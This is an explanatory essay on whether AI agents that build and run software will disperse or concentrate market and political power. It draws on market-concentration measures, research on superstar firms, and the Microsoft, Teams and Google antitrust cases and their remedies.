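# AI-run software and the concentration of power: lessons from regulating software platforms

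## Software companies, market power and the role of labour

Software companies write a program once and then supply it to many users, either as copies or as an online service run on their own servers. Microsoft, Google and Meta became some of the largest companies in the world this way, with few employees relative to their sales. Several of their products are platforms, through which other businesses reach users, such as operating systems, app stores and search engines. Governments in the United States and Europe have tried since the 1990s to limit how platform owners use that position, and have found it hard.

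AI systems now do much of the work of building and running software. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, can write a program, test it, put it online and respond to customer complaints. It isn't clear who will gain. Cheap software labour might help thousands of small firms compete with the large ones, or it might help the large ones operate without relying on anyone else. The answer matters for market power, a firm's ability to raise prices, worsen terms or exclude rivals without losing much business. It also matters for political power, the ability to shape, delay or resist public decisions.

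### Why software favours large firms

Suppose a program costs $50 million to build and $1 per user per year to run. In its first year the average cost per user is $50 million divided by the number of users, plus $1.

| Users | Share of the building cost | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $500 | $501 |
| 1 million | $50 | $51 |
| 10 million | $5 | $6 |
| 100 million | $0.50 | $1.50 |

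At a price of $60, a firm with a million users can make a profit, while a rival with an equally good program and 100,000 users loses $441 per user. Carmakers have economies of scale too, but each additional car takes steel and labour, so their average cost stops falling much sooner.

AI models have the same cost structure at a larger scale. *Big techs' AI empire*, by the economists Gambacorta and Shreeti of the Bank for International Settlements, cites training costs that often exceed $100 million for a foundation model, a large AI model that serves as the base for many products. The paper also notes that these costs can fall, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek, which was reportedly much cheaper to train than OpenAI's GPT-4.

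Fixed costs alone would not protect a large firm for long, because a rich rival could also spend the $50 million. The rival would then have to win users, which network effects make difficult. A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as others use it. A better messaging app, for example, is of little use if none of your friends are on it. On platforms the effect works through other businesses, since developers write programs for the system with the most users and users choose the system with the most programs. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, mention strong network effects as one explanation for the dominance of Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and Uber.

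Switching costs are the money, time and data a customer loses by changing supplier, and they can keep customers with a supplier they would rather leave. If moving its records and retraining its staff would cost a business $200,000, its present supplier can charge almost $200,000 more than an equally good competitor before the business has a reason to leave. Suppliers can also raise switching costs deliberately. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, charge customers a fee for taking their data elsewhere. According to Gambacorta and Shreeti, the large providers' fees exceed both the added cost of the transfer and what smaller competitors charge.

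Data can work in the same direction. A search engine with more users collects more data on searches and clicks, which its engineers can use to improve the results. Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a "cloud-model-data loop" in AI, in which a company that owns the computing power trains better models, the models attract users, and their use produces data for the next models. They have not measured the loop, but they say it is stronger when the private data are better and weaker when the benefit of additional data falls quickly.

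### How regulators measure concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales. The simplest measure adds up the shares of the four largest firms. Competition authorities prefer the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10% of a market give an HHI of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The index is near zero for a market of many small firms and 10,000 for a monopoly (Department of Justice, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, 2024). The economist Albert Hirschman introduced it in 1945, and Orris Herfindahl applied it to the American steel industry in a 1950 dissertation (ProMarket, *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured*, 2024).

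Squaring gives large firms extra weight. In the example, the leader has 40% of sales but contributes more than half of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index, which is 3.3 here.

The index matters in law mainly when companies merge. Under *Guideline 1* of the merger guidelines that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, the agencies presume a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The rise equals twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares. If the firms with 20% and 10% in the example merged, the index would rise by 2 × 20 × 10 = 400, well above the 100-point threshold. The companies can rebut the presumption with evidence.

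These thresholds have changed with opinion. The 2010 guidelines set them at 2,500 and 200 (Congressional Research Service, 2024), and the 2023 guidelines returned to the 1982 figures. Andrew Ferguson, who became head of the FTC in 2025, told staff in a memorandum that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect (quoted in Conversable Economist's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines Will Remain*, 2025). Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a lawyers' handbook, still treats those guidelines as the basis of agency review.

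The test has two large gaps for software. The presumption never applies to a firm that reaches 90% of a market by winning users rather than by merging. A firm with 60% of a market that buys a young competitor with 0.5% raises the index by only 60 points, even if that competitor was the one most likely to replace it.

### Why concentration does not prove market power

A high concentration index can mean that the leading firms have shut out competitors, or that customers chose them because they are better. Economists have argued over this since at least the 1950s, when Joe Bain associated concentration with barriers to entry and collusion. Harold Demsetz replied in 1973 that competition itself moves sales towards the most efficient firms. Autor and colleagues built on this kind of explanation. In their model, when customers can compare prices more easily, inefficient firms lose sales and close,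 the best firms grow, and concentration rises *because* competition became tougher.

Carl Shapiro, Chad Syverson and other specialists in competition economics have warned against inferring market power directly from concentration, and Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reviews their arguments. It matters why concentration rose, and one can find that out only by studying each market. It also helps to look at markups, the gap between price and the cost of one more unit. One estimate that Akimitsu cites has the average American markup rising from 21% in 1980 to 61%, though Syverson cautions that estimates from company accounts rest on strong assumptions. Markups are especially hard to interpret for software, because a firm that has to recover $50 million from customers who cost it $1 each must charge far more than $1 to survive.

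Whether Amazon, Microsoft and Google operate in a highly concentrated market can also depend on which customers and services the analyst includes. Cloud computing scores 1,410 on Akimitsu's calculation, below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Gambacorta and Shreeti look at the narrower business of renting out raw computing infrastructure, the part most relevant to AI, and give the three companies nearly 75% of it. Three firms that split 75% evenly contribute 1,875 points, which is above the threshold even before other firms are counted, and an uneven split contributes more.

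### The evidence on superstar firms and software

Autor and colleagues used the US Economic Census, which surveys businesses every five years, to follow 676 industries from 1982 to 2012. These industries belong to six sectors that make up about 80% of American employment and output. Sales became more concentrated in all six. The four largest firms' share of an industry's sales rose on average by 1.0 percentage point every five years in manufacturing and by 0.8 in services. In retail it rose by 2.3 points every five years, or about 14 points over the thirty years.

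Their main interest was labour's share of income. In manufacturing industries where the four largest firms' market share rose by ten points more than in others over five years, payroll as a share of value added fell by about 1.5 points more. Most of the overall decline came from sales moving to "superstar" firms that already spent little of their revenue on wages. The typical firm's labour share changed much less.

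Autor and colleagues found that concentration rose more in sales than in employment. An earlier study had named this pattern "scale without mass", meaning that firms hold large market shares with relatively few workers. When Autor and colleagues measured concentration by employees instead of sales, the link with the falling labour share disappeared. A regulator who judged a firm's importance by its headcount would miss software companies like Google and Facebook.

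These are correlations across industries, and several causes could produce them. Autor and colleagues doubt that weak antitrust enforcement is the main cause, because Europe had similar trends despite stricter authorities, and because the industries that concentrated most also had faster productivity growth. They suggest other possible causes, including network effects and the fixed cost of software, but do not separate their effects.

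In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, the economist James Bessen (2020) tested the software explanation more directly by studying proprietary systems, the software that firms build for their own use, such as a retailer's program for managing stock. Firms in concentrated industries may simply have more money for software, so a correlation alone would prove little. Bessen therefore used instrumental variables, a statistical method that relies only on differences in software use that concentration itself should not have caused. On these estimates, proprietary software accounts for most of the rise in industry concentration, and the top four firms in each industry benefit disproportionately. The results depend on the assumption that concentration did not cause those differences, but they are better evidence of causation than the census correlations.

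Firms spent $234 billion in 2019 on custom software and software for their own use, nearly as much as on industrial equipment other than computers, according to *Unlocking Frontier Technology* (Bessen, 2021). Only about 4% of software developers worked in industries associated with Big Tech. *The New Goliaths* (Bessen, 2022) argues that firms' own software systems have made leading firms much harder to displace. If that is right, the price of software labour affects competition among supermarkets and banks as well as among software companies. An AI agent that could build a small chain a stock system like a leading retailer's would remove part of the leader's advantage.

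Later work has challenged the premise that concentration rose. Benkard, Yurukoglu and Zhang (2021), in *Concentration in Product Markets*, defined markets as an antitrust authority would, by grouping products that consumers might substitute for one another. In these narrow markets, the median HHI fell from 2,362 in 1994 to 2,045 in 2019. Large corporations can dominate a whole sector in census data and still face more competitors for each product they sell. Atkinson and Lage de Sousa (2021), in *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think-tank, used census data, but for 2002 to 2017, and found that the average top-four share rose by only one percentage point.

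The challenge is serious, though less so for software. Chicago Booth Review's *Does America Have an Antitrust Problem?* points out that the 337 markets studied by Benkard and colleagues are all consumer markets, with no goods that businesses buy as inputs. The study therefore leaves out business software. Although the median fell to 2,045, that is above the current American threshold of 1,800, so more than half of these markets would now count as highly concentrated.

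Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2022), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that the share of the largest 1% of American corporations has risen persistently over the past century, and was rising long before anyone sold software. The rise was strongest in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, and those industries also grew faster. This evidence suggests that software is the latest of several technologies that reward size. Their growth in output is also a reason not to treat every increase in concentration as harmful.

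### Why software firms are hard to regulate

Many software products are free to users, but competition law was developed around prices. To define a market, an authority usually asks whether the only seller of a product could profitably raise its price by about 5%. This test doesn't work for a free product, because 5% of zero is zero. Revenue shares, which are usually used to calculate the HHI, don't help either when users pay nothing. The harm may be more advertising, weaker privacy or a lack of improvement in the product, and an authority has to prove it by comparing the actual market with a hypothetical one.

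A court case can also take years, during which the product changes many times and the rival that complained may close. Fast change also gives the defendant a credible argument that new technology will soon end its dominance without court action, as has sometimes happened.

The regulator also knows far less than the firm. Whether a search engine's ranking favours its owner's shopping service depends on code that changes constantly and on experiments that only the owner can run on real users. An authority can demand documents, but it needs staff who know what to ask for, and those staff can leave. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division presented it as good news for young lawyers that applicants no longer needed the substantial record the division used to expect.

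Software crosses borders more easily than the law does. A company can have its headquarters in one country, its servers in another and users around the world, and it can withhold a feature from a country whose rules it dislikes. Gambacorta and Shreeti add that even within one country, the AI supply chain spans several markets overseen by different authorities, whose goals may differ.

The hardest obstacle to regulation may be users' dependence on the service. Once millions of people and businesses depend on it, an order that breaks it or takes it away hurts the public that the regulator means to protect. A fine avoids that harm but leaves the firm's position unchanged. Dependence also helps a company politically, because it can warn users that a proposed law will spoil a service they rely on every day. The economist Luigi Zingales, whom Akimitsu cites, describes a loop in which market power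 gives a firm the means and the motive to seek political power, which then protects its market power.

None of these difficulties comes from the number of people a software firm employs, so replacing employees with AI agents does not ease them and probably makes the problem of speed worse.

### What labour does in a software market

Labour is a cost that keeps entrants out. The $50 million in the example could be the pay of 100 engineers at $250,000 a year for two years. If AI agents did the same work for $5 million, the average cost per user would fall from $501 to $51 for the firm with 100,000 users, and from $51 to $6 for the firm with a million. The smaller firm's disadvantage would shrink from $450 per user to $45. Its other disadvantages would remain, because cheaper code doesn't bring over users' friends or transfer their data. An AI feature also adds a new expense, because the firm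 pays for inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers or actions, with every use.

Labour also limits how much one firm can manage. A company that enters a new business has to hire people, supervise them and settle their disagreements. At some point, buying from another firm costs less than running one more department, which is roughly how economists since Ronald Coase have explained why firms stop growing. Large American firms became narrower in the period that Autor and colleagues studied. The largest firm in an industry operated on average in 13 other industries in 1982, and in fewer than nine by 2012. Companies like Amazon, which dominated several industries at once, were exceptions. Autor and colleagues interpret the 'narrowing' as firms specialising in what they do best. The difficulty of managing many businesses is plausibly part of the reason, but they did not test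 for it. If it is, AI agents that need little supervision could reverse the trend.

Employees can also check a company's power by refusing to cooperate. Engineers can resign, strike, talk to journalists or decline to build something they think is wrong, and each refusal does more damage to a firm that has few workers with rare skills. Indexes of market concentration don't measure this check. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, calls AI a form of "synthetic labor" that works without fatigue and that a firm can copy almost instantly. A firm that relies on it needs the consent of fewer people. An AI system may also decline some requests, but the company that trains it largely decides which ones.

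### Two opposing hypotheses

Under the dispersal hypothesis, labour is mainly an entry cost. Cheaper labour lets many small firms build what only large ones could afford, so customers get more choice and the leading firms' market shares and markups fall. Under the consolidation hypothesis, by contrast, labour is mainly a limit on firm size. Firms that already have the users, data and computing power add one product after another because they no longer need to hire a department for each.

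Dispersal should increase the number of entrants that survive and reduce the top four firms' share of narrowly defined markets. Survival is a stricter test than the number of new apps. Consolidation should raise the average number of industries per leading firm back above nine and widen the gap between concentration in sales and concentration in employment.

Both could also be right, at different layers of the industry. Zeytoon-Nejad expects AI to encourage new businesses and also thinks it may increase concentration. A thousand small software firms might compete fiercely with one another while all of them rent their models and computing power from the same few suppliers. Akimitsu calculated the HHI for each layer of the AI supply chain and found that it rises steeply towards the physical inputs:

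| Layer | HHI |
|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Leading-edge lithography (the machines that print chips) | 10,000 |

The low figure for models is evidence against the simplest form of consolidation, in which one AI company already sells to everybody. But the figure covers model use across all customers, and a business that has built its product around one supplier's model may face high switching costs even if the market looks competitive from outside.

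Under either hypothesis, if agents replace most software staff, firms will lose the employees who might have refused to help owners misuse their power. A market spread across many firms would still leave each owner with less power to misuse and give customers more alternatives.

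## Microsoft: the antitrust trial and the bundling of business software

Throughout the 1990s Microsoft supplied the operating system for more than 90% of personal computers with Intel-compatible chips. In 1998 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued the company for protecting that position illegally. The case, *United States v. Microsoft*, left a detailed record of how a software company can keep rivals out, much of it from Microsoft's own emails.

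### The applications barrier to entry

People want an operating system for the programs it runs. A program written for one system won't run on another until its developer adapts, or ports, it, which is slow and expensive. In November 1999, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described the resulting network effect in his *Findings of Fact*. Developers write first for the system with the most users, and users choose the system with the most programs, including programs they might want only later, so each choice reinforces the other. A new system has neither users nor programs, and although many developers would write for it if enough others did, few want to go first. Jackson called this the "applications barrier to entry".

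IBM ran into the barrier with OS/2 Warp, which it launched in late 1994. It spent tens of millions of dollars attracting developers and copying part of the Windows interfaces, which programs use to call on the operating system. At its peak OS/2 had 10% of the market and about 2,500 programs, while Windows came to have more than 70,000. IBM stopped trying to attract developers in 1996. It also made PCs, and had calculated that it would lose 70 to 90% of its PC sales volume if it didn't install Windows 95.

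Microsoft could therefore set its prices without considering its rivals, and it did so for Windows 98. In a 1997 internal study, it considered charging $49 for an upgrade but found that $89 would bring in the most revenue, and it charged $89.

Much of the barrier was programmers' labour. Jackson thought that no newcomer could afford to create a comparable stock of programs, and that too few people would write them for free. Copying the Windows interfaces was "virtually impossible", because Microsoft kept adding new ones. If porting a program cost $100,000, porting 70,000 of them would cost $7 billion. If AI agents could port each one for $1,000, the total would be $70 million, which a well-funded start-up could pay. This supports the dispersal hypothesis, although the start-up would still have to retrain users and get its system onto the PCs sold in shops.

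### What Microsoft did to Netscape and Java

Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994. Navigator ran on top of Windows, so people could adopt it without giving anything up. It also ran on more than 15 other operating systems, and a program that used only Navigator's own interfaces would work on all of them without porting. Java, a programming language that Sun Microsystems announced in May 1995, was also meant to let programs run on different operating systems without porting, and Netscape shipped the software needed to run Java programs with every copy of Navigator. Software that sits between the operating system and other programs is called middleware. If enough good programs had relied on it, users could have chosen any operating system, and the applications barrier would have eroded.

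Navigator and Java were still far from replacing Windows as a platform for applications. Together they had fewer than 1,000 programming interfaces, while Windows 98 had nearly 10,000. But Bill Gates had warned Microsoft's executives in May 1995 that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system".

According to the District Court, Microsoft first tried to talk Netscape out of competing. At a meeting on 21 June 1995, it proposed that Netscape build on Microsoft's internet technology in Windows 95 instead of offering developers an alternative. In return, Netscape would get privileged access to technical information. A Microsoft representative had told Netscape's chief executive that, depending on the outcome, Netscape would get an interface it needed either immediately or in three months. Netscape declined and got the interface in late October, too late for most of the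 holiday season.

Microsoft then closed off the routes by which browsers reached users. It gave Internet Explorer away, stopped PC makers from removing it, limited how they could promote Navigator, and offered internet providers such as AOL benefits for favouring its browser. IBM and Gateway, which resisted Microsoft, paid more for Windows than Compaq, Dell and Hewlett-Packard did. Navigator's share of browser use fell from above 70% in early 1996 to around 50% in late summer 1998, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5% to around 50%. Internet Explorer had become about as good as Navigator by late 1996, but according to a 1998 Microsoft presentation, many customers still had no strong reason to switch. In November 1998 Netscape agreed to sell itself to AOL. Netscape's problem was distribution, so a start-up whose AI agents write code as good as a large company's could lose in the same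 way.

Microsoft used incompatibility against Java. It had a licence from Sun to distribute Java, and it built a fast version for Windows that would not run programs using Sun's method of accessing Windows features. Its programming tools also steered developers towards extensions that worked properly only with Microsoft's version, without warning them. When a court ordered Microsoft in November 1998 to support Sun's method, its engineers needed only a few weeks to do so.

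Jackson acknowledged that the free browser had benefited consumers by improving quality and lowering prices. He also found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would by then have created real competition for Windows if Microsoft had left them alone. The second finding later helped Microsoft avoid a breakup.

### From the complaint to the settlement

The Justice Department and the states filed their complaints on 18 May 1998. The trial ran from October 1998 to June 1999, and Jackson issued his findings of fact on 5 November. After nearly four months of failed mediation, he ruled on 3 April 2000 that Microsoft had illegally maintained its operating-system monopoly, attempted to monopolise browsers, and tied Internet Explorer to Windows, meaning that customers who wanted Windows had to take the browser with it. On 7 June 2000 he ordered a structural remedy, meaning a change in ownership,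 that would split Microsoft into an operating-systems company and an applications company.

Microsoft appealed, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit decided *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001) on 28 June 2001. The judges upheld most of the monopoly-maintenance charge. They reversed the browser charge because the government had neither defined a browser market nor shown what kept competitors out of it, and they sent the tying claim back for reconsideration under a different legal test. They also vacated the breakup order because Jackson had refused to hear evidence on it and had explained it in four paragraphs, and because most of the violations behind it no longer stood. They sent the case to another judge because Jackson had given secret interviews to journalists.

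The Court of Appeals used a low standard of proof for liability and suggested a higher one for a breakup. Microsoft was liable if excluding young rivals could reasonably have helped it keep its monopoly, since nobody can reconstruct how Navigator would have developed if left alone. A breakup would require clearer evidence that the exclusion had caused Microsoft's dominance. That evidence barely exists when a company destroys a rival early, so a court can find the company liable more easily than it can break it up. The government faced the same difficulty when it asked courts to break up Google.

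The judges also doubted that Microsoft could be divided easily. Courts had mostly used breakups to undo mergers, and Microsoft offered evidence that it had grown from within and had one sales organisation and one legal department for all its products. This bears on the consolidation hypothesis because a company that uses AI agents to build its new products, instead of buying the firms that make them, would never trigger the merger thresholds, and a court would have fewer natural lines along which to split it.

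Microsoft and the Justice Department settled in November 2001. The settlement took effect through the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) and consisted of conduct remedies, which change how a firm behaves and leave its ownership intact. Most of its terms answered something that Microsoft had done:

| Microsoft's conduct | Term of the settlement |
|---|---|
| Charged PC makers that resisted it more for Windows | One published price schedule for the largest PC makers, and no retaliation |
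| Limited how PC makers could promote Navigator | PC makers may install and display rival middleware |
| Stopped PC makers from removing Internet Explorer | PC makers and users may hide it and set another default |
| Withheld an interface from Netscape | Microsoft must disclose the Windows interfaces that its own middleware uses |
| Rewarded developers for using its version of Java | No rewards to developers for avoiding rival platforms |

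The settlement let PC makers hide the Internet Explorer icon, but it did not ban bundling. The browser stayed inside Windows, and Microsoft could keep adding products.

Three software experts formed a technical committee to help enforce the terms. The U.S. Department of Justice described them as full-time, independent monitors working on site. They gave the government some of the technical knowledge that regulators usually lack.

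### What the case achieved

The settlement expired on 12 May 2011. The U.S. Department of Justice declared it a success in *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011). It said that nearly every market for desktop middleware, including browsers and media players, had become more competitive since 2002, and it thought the settlement had also helped cloud computing and mobile devices to develop. However, the department was the plaintiff assessing its own work, and an increase in competition after the settlement does not prove that the settlement caused it.

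A better argument for the case concerns Google. Google's early users mostly had Windows PCs, and a growing share of them used Internet Explorer. Microsoft could have penalised PC makers for promoting Google, much as it had for promoting Netscape's Navigator, but from 2002 the settlement prohibited it from retaliating against those that promoted rival middleware. Google faced nothing comparable to Microsoft's campaign against Netscape. However, this argument depends on something that did not happen, and Microsoft may have held back for other reasons or recognised the value of search too late.

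Those who think the case changed little can point out that in 2011 the Justice Department still called cloud and mobile products only "potential" threats to Windows, and named no desktop system that had overcome the applications barrier. Jackson had written in 1999, before any remedy existed, that the internet could displace the PC operating system as the main platform for software. Google and the smartphone might have displaced it without court action.

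The sceptics' strongest evidence is Microsoft's record on disclosure. In 2002 Microsoft said it would publish the interfaces and license 113 communications protocols, the rules by which Windows PCs exchange data with servers, as Datamation reported. Licensees needed documentation good enough to build on, but by 2006 the U.S. Department of Justice and the states were concerned that Microsoft could not turn the technical committee's work into better documentation on time. Microsoft offered to let licensees see its server source code as well. The parties agreed to extend the disclosure duty from 2007 to 2009, and later to 2011. In April 2011, three weeks before the duty expired, they were still correcting known faults in the documentation, according to a status report by the U.S. Department of Justice (2011).

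The case probably restrained Microsoft at a time when Google was vulnerable, though the evidence is circumstantial. It did not restore the competition that Netscape might have brought. The bans were easier to enforce than the disclosure duties, because a PC maker notices immediately when Microsoft raises the price it pays, while a competitor may discover a gap in the documentation only after months of trying to build a product with it. AI agents could find these gaps sooner by testing documentation automatically, so disclosure duties may work better now than they did in 2006.

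### Teams and the Office suites

Microsoft now sells much of its business software as a service (SaaS), meaning it runs on the supplier's servers and customers use it online, usually by subscription. Companies subscribe to its Office 365 and Microsoft 365 suites, which contain Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. When Microsoft launched Teams, a program for messaging and video meetings, it included Teams in these suites by default.

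Companies that already paid for Office received Teams at no extra charge, so Slack, which made a competing messaging program, had to persuade them to pay for a second one. Slack complained to the European Commission in 2020 that bundling Teams with Office gave Teams an unfair advantage, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft avoids EU fine by agreeing to unbundle Teams from Microsoft 365* (2025).

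The European Commission opened a formal investigation in July 2023 and sent Microsoft its charges in June 2024. The Commission's *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns* summarises its preliminary view that Microsoft had been tying Teams to its dominant Office programs since at least April 2019. Limits on how well rival tools worked with Outlook and Word added to the advantage this gave Teams. The Commission also suspected that the bundle protected Office from companies that sell individual programs. Jackson had similarly found that Microsoft promoted Internet Explorer mainly to protect Windows.

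Microsoft had begun selling some suites without Teams during the investigation, but the Commission considered this insufficient. In September 2025 it accepted a longer list of commitments and made them binding:

- Microsoft must offer the suites without Teams at a lower price. After rivals and customers had commented, it widened the price difference for some suites by 50%.
- It may not give larger percentage discounts on suites with Teams than on those without, which would cancel the difference.
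- Competing tools must be able to work with certain Microsoft products, and customers in Europe can take their Teams messages to another supplier.

The difference in price between the suite with Teams and the suite without it sets the price a competitor has to beat. If the suite costs €3 less per user without Teams, a customer can buy a rival program for €3 and pay nothing extra. If the suite costs the same either way, even a €1 program is an additional expense.

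The commitments on moving data and on interoperability (the ability of products from different suppliers to work together) last ten years, and the rest last seven. A trustee monitors them, and disputes it cannot settle go to fast-track arbitration. If Microsoft breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first proving that it violated competition law. By making the commitments, Microsoft avoided a fine and a finding that it had broken the law. Microsoft says it applied the new prices worldwide from November 2025, so the European case changed what customers paid in countries whose authorities had taken no action.

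### Whether the commitments came in time

The commitments came about five years after Slack's complaint and almost six and a half years after April 2019. In 2001 the Court of Appeals had said that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry". By 2025 Slack belonged to Salesforce, a much larger software company, just as AOL had bought Netscape before the Microsoft trial ended. Newsday reported that Salesforce's president, Sabastian Niles, spoke of "many years of lost competition". The dates support that view, though Salesforce had an interest in promoting it.

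Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called such settlements particularly important in fast-moving digital markets, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. A full decision followed by appeals would probably have taken longer. Rivals and customers raised no serious objections to the terms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Teams Settlement Offer Ends EU Abuse Probe* (2025). Slack and the other complainant, the German video-conferencing company alfaview, withdrew their complaints. Their acceptance suggests that the terms were useful to them, but it doesn't show that customers will leave Teams. Many businesses have years of messages in Teams and are used to working with it, so a modest discount may not persuade them to switch. A better measure of the settlement's effect will be how many customers choose the cheaper suites and then buy a competing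 tool.

The commitments came too late to help Slack as an independent challenger. They may still help the makers of newer workplace tools, since they run until 2032 and some until 2035. But they concern Teams, and Microsoft can add other products to its suites. If AI agents make new products quicker to build, a regulator that needs six years for each bundle will fall further behind.

The *Proposed decision* (2026) of Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, published in October, proposes giving Microsoft's business software as a whole "strategic market status", which would allow the regulator to set rules for it in advance. More than a million British businesses and public bodies use these products, according to *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026). The rules could cover bundling and compatibility, and the investigation also covers how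 easily customers can combine Microsoft's software with other companies' AI services.

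## Google: court findings and remedies in search and advertising

In October 2020 the US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google for illegally protecting its monopoly in internet search. In January 2023 the department sued again over the software that sells advertising space on other companies' websites. Google lost both cases, but neither judge broke it up. In the search case the judge also had to estimate how much competition generative AI would bring without court intervention.

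### How default payments kept rivals small

A new phone sends searches to its browser's default search engine. Owners can change the setting, but many never do. Google paid browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default, under contracts that shut out other search engines. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021, and Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used the contracts to maintain illegal monopolies in search and in the text adverts shown with search results. His *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) restated the main findings and set out the remedies.

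Each default brought Google more queries and more data on what people searched for and which results they clicked. Google used that data to find more websites, rank results and keep them current. Better results attracted users and advertisers, and the revenue paid for the next round of defaults. On mobile phones Google had 94.9% of searches and Microsoft's Bing 1.3%, so Google could learn from about 73 queries for every one that Bing received. On desktop computers, where Bing has its own default placement, Mehta found Bing's quality comparable to Google's. This suggests defaults explain a good part of the gap on phones.

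The difference in data matters most for rare queries, which make up a large share of all searches. If one search engine has received an unusual query a thousand times and another has received it twice, the second has almost no evidence of which results people find useful.

The loop also made it hard for rivals to outbid Google for the defaults. Suppose Google earns 10 cents per search and a smaller rival, with fewer advertisers and worse results, earns 4 cents. If the rival offers a phone maker all 4 cents, Google can offer 5 and still keep 5. The payments also gave Apple a reason not to build a search engine, which its executive Eddy Cue did not dispute. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that investors regarded search as Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone".

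Programming labour is a smaller part of the barrier to entry in search than it was in operating systems. AI agents could write a new search engine cheaply, but they could not supply years of users' queries or default placement on the iPhone. Mehta found that large language models had reduced but not eliminated the need for user data. The search case therefore gives little support to the dispersal hypothesis.

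### What the search judgment requires

Mehta issued his opinion on remedies on 2 September 2025. The two sides then disagreed about what it meant, and he issued the final judgment on 5 December. Most of the judgment took effect on 3 February 2026, and it lasts six years.

Google may no longer make exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, its AI chatbot. It also may not require partners to take one product in order to get another. For example, a phone maker can get Google's app store without installing Google Search. Contracts that make Google the default search engine can last no more than a year and cannot renew automatically. Badini (2025), in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, explains that partners can also choose the default search engine separately for each device and each place where people search.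 A company could choose Google for a phone's browser and a competitor for its voice assistant.

Google must also share some of its data with "qualified competitors", companies that have shown they will use the data to compete with Google in search or AI. These companies receive part of Google's search index (the database of web pages from which it draws results) and some records of users' queries and clicks. Google does not have to share its advertising data, ranking methods or trained AI models.

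These competitors can license Google's search results and text adverts and show them to their own users until they have built enough of their own technology. This arrangement, called syndication, lasts five years. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, notes that a competitor may use it for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and that the share is meant to fall after that. Competitors may not use the syndicated results to train language models.

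A technical committee helps the government and the court enforce these terms, as in the Microsoft settlement. Its first three members were in place by May 2026. Sharma, whose research a competitor of Google helped fund, thinks the data and syndication terms could let new companies enter if the prices are low and the data is recent. The parties still have to settle many such details. In late October Google complained to the court that the government was demanding measures beyond the original order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. There were similar problems with Microsoft's disclosure duties. The Google judgment lasts six years, and time spent arguing over the data counts toward that term.

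Mehta rejected several other conduct rules. He refused to ban self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it, because he saw no legal or factual basis for it. He also rejected a general ban on retaliation as too vague. That kind of rule may have protected the young Google from Microsoft.

### Why Google kept Chrome and the right to pay

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome, whose default setting accounts for 20% of American searches. Mehta applied the test from the decision that reversed Microsoft's breakup, which requires clearer proof that illegal conduct caused the company's dominance. He accepted that the exclusive contracts had contributed significantly to Google's dominance. But Google also had the best search engine, a strong brand and a long record of innovation, and after two trials he could not attribute enough of its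 dominance to the contracts to justify a sale. The effect of the contracts is hard to separate from the quality of the search engine, because the contracts supplied many of the queries that improved it. Mehta acknowledged this but still held the uncertainty against the government.

He also had practical objections. More than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, but the case concerned only the American market. Like Microsoft, Google had built its product itself, so the court had no merger to undo. Chrome also depends on Google's systems for signing in, storing data, security and updates, so a buyer might have ended up with a much worse browser. The government had also asked for a possible sale of the Android operating system if competition had not improved after five years. Its own economist, Tasneem Chipty, agreed that this "seemed to go too far".

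The government also wanted to end nearly all of Google's payments for distribution. Mehta thought the reasons for a ban were sound, but he worried about its effects. Apple might keep Google as the default because it was the best search engine, and Google would then save tens of billions of dollars. If Apple switched, it would probably earn less, because other search engines could not pay as much. Mozilla feared that lower payments could put its Firefox browser out of business, and Samsung warned of higher phone prices. The payments were allowed to continue partly because companies that might have helped a rival had come to depend on them.

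The opinion discusses three estimates of how much market share Google might lose:

| Remedy | Estimated shift to rivals | Did Mehta order it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on payments | 31% (Chipty) | No |
| Sale of Chrome | 7% (Chipty) | No |
| Giving Bing Google's data on rare queries | About 1%, desktop only (Allcott study) | Partly |

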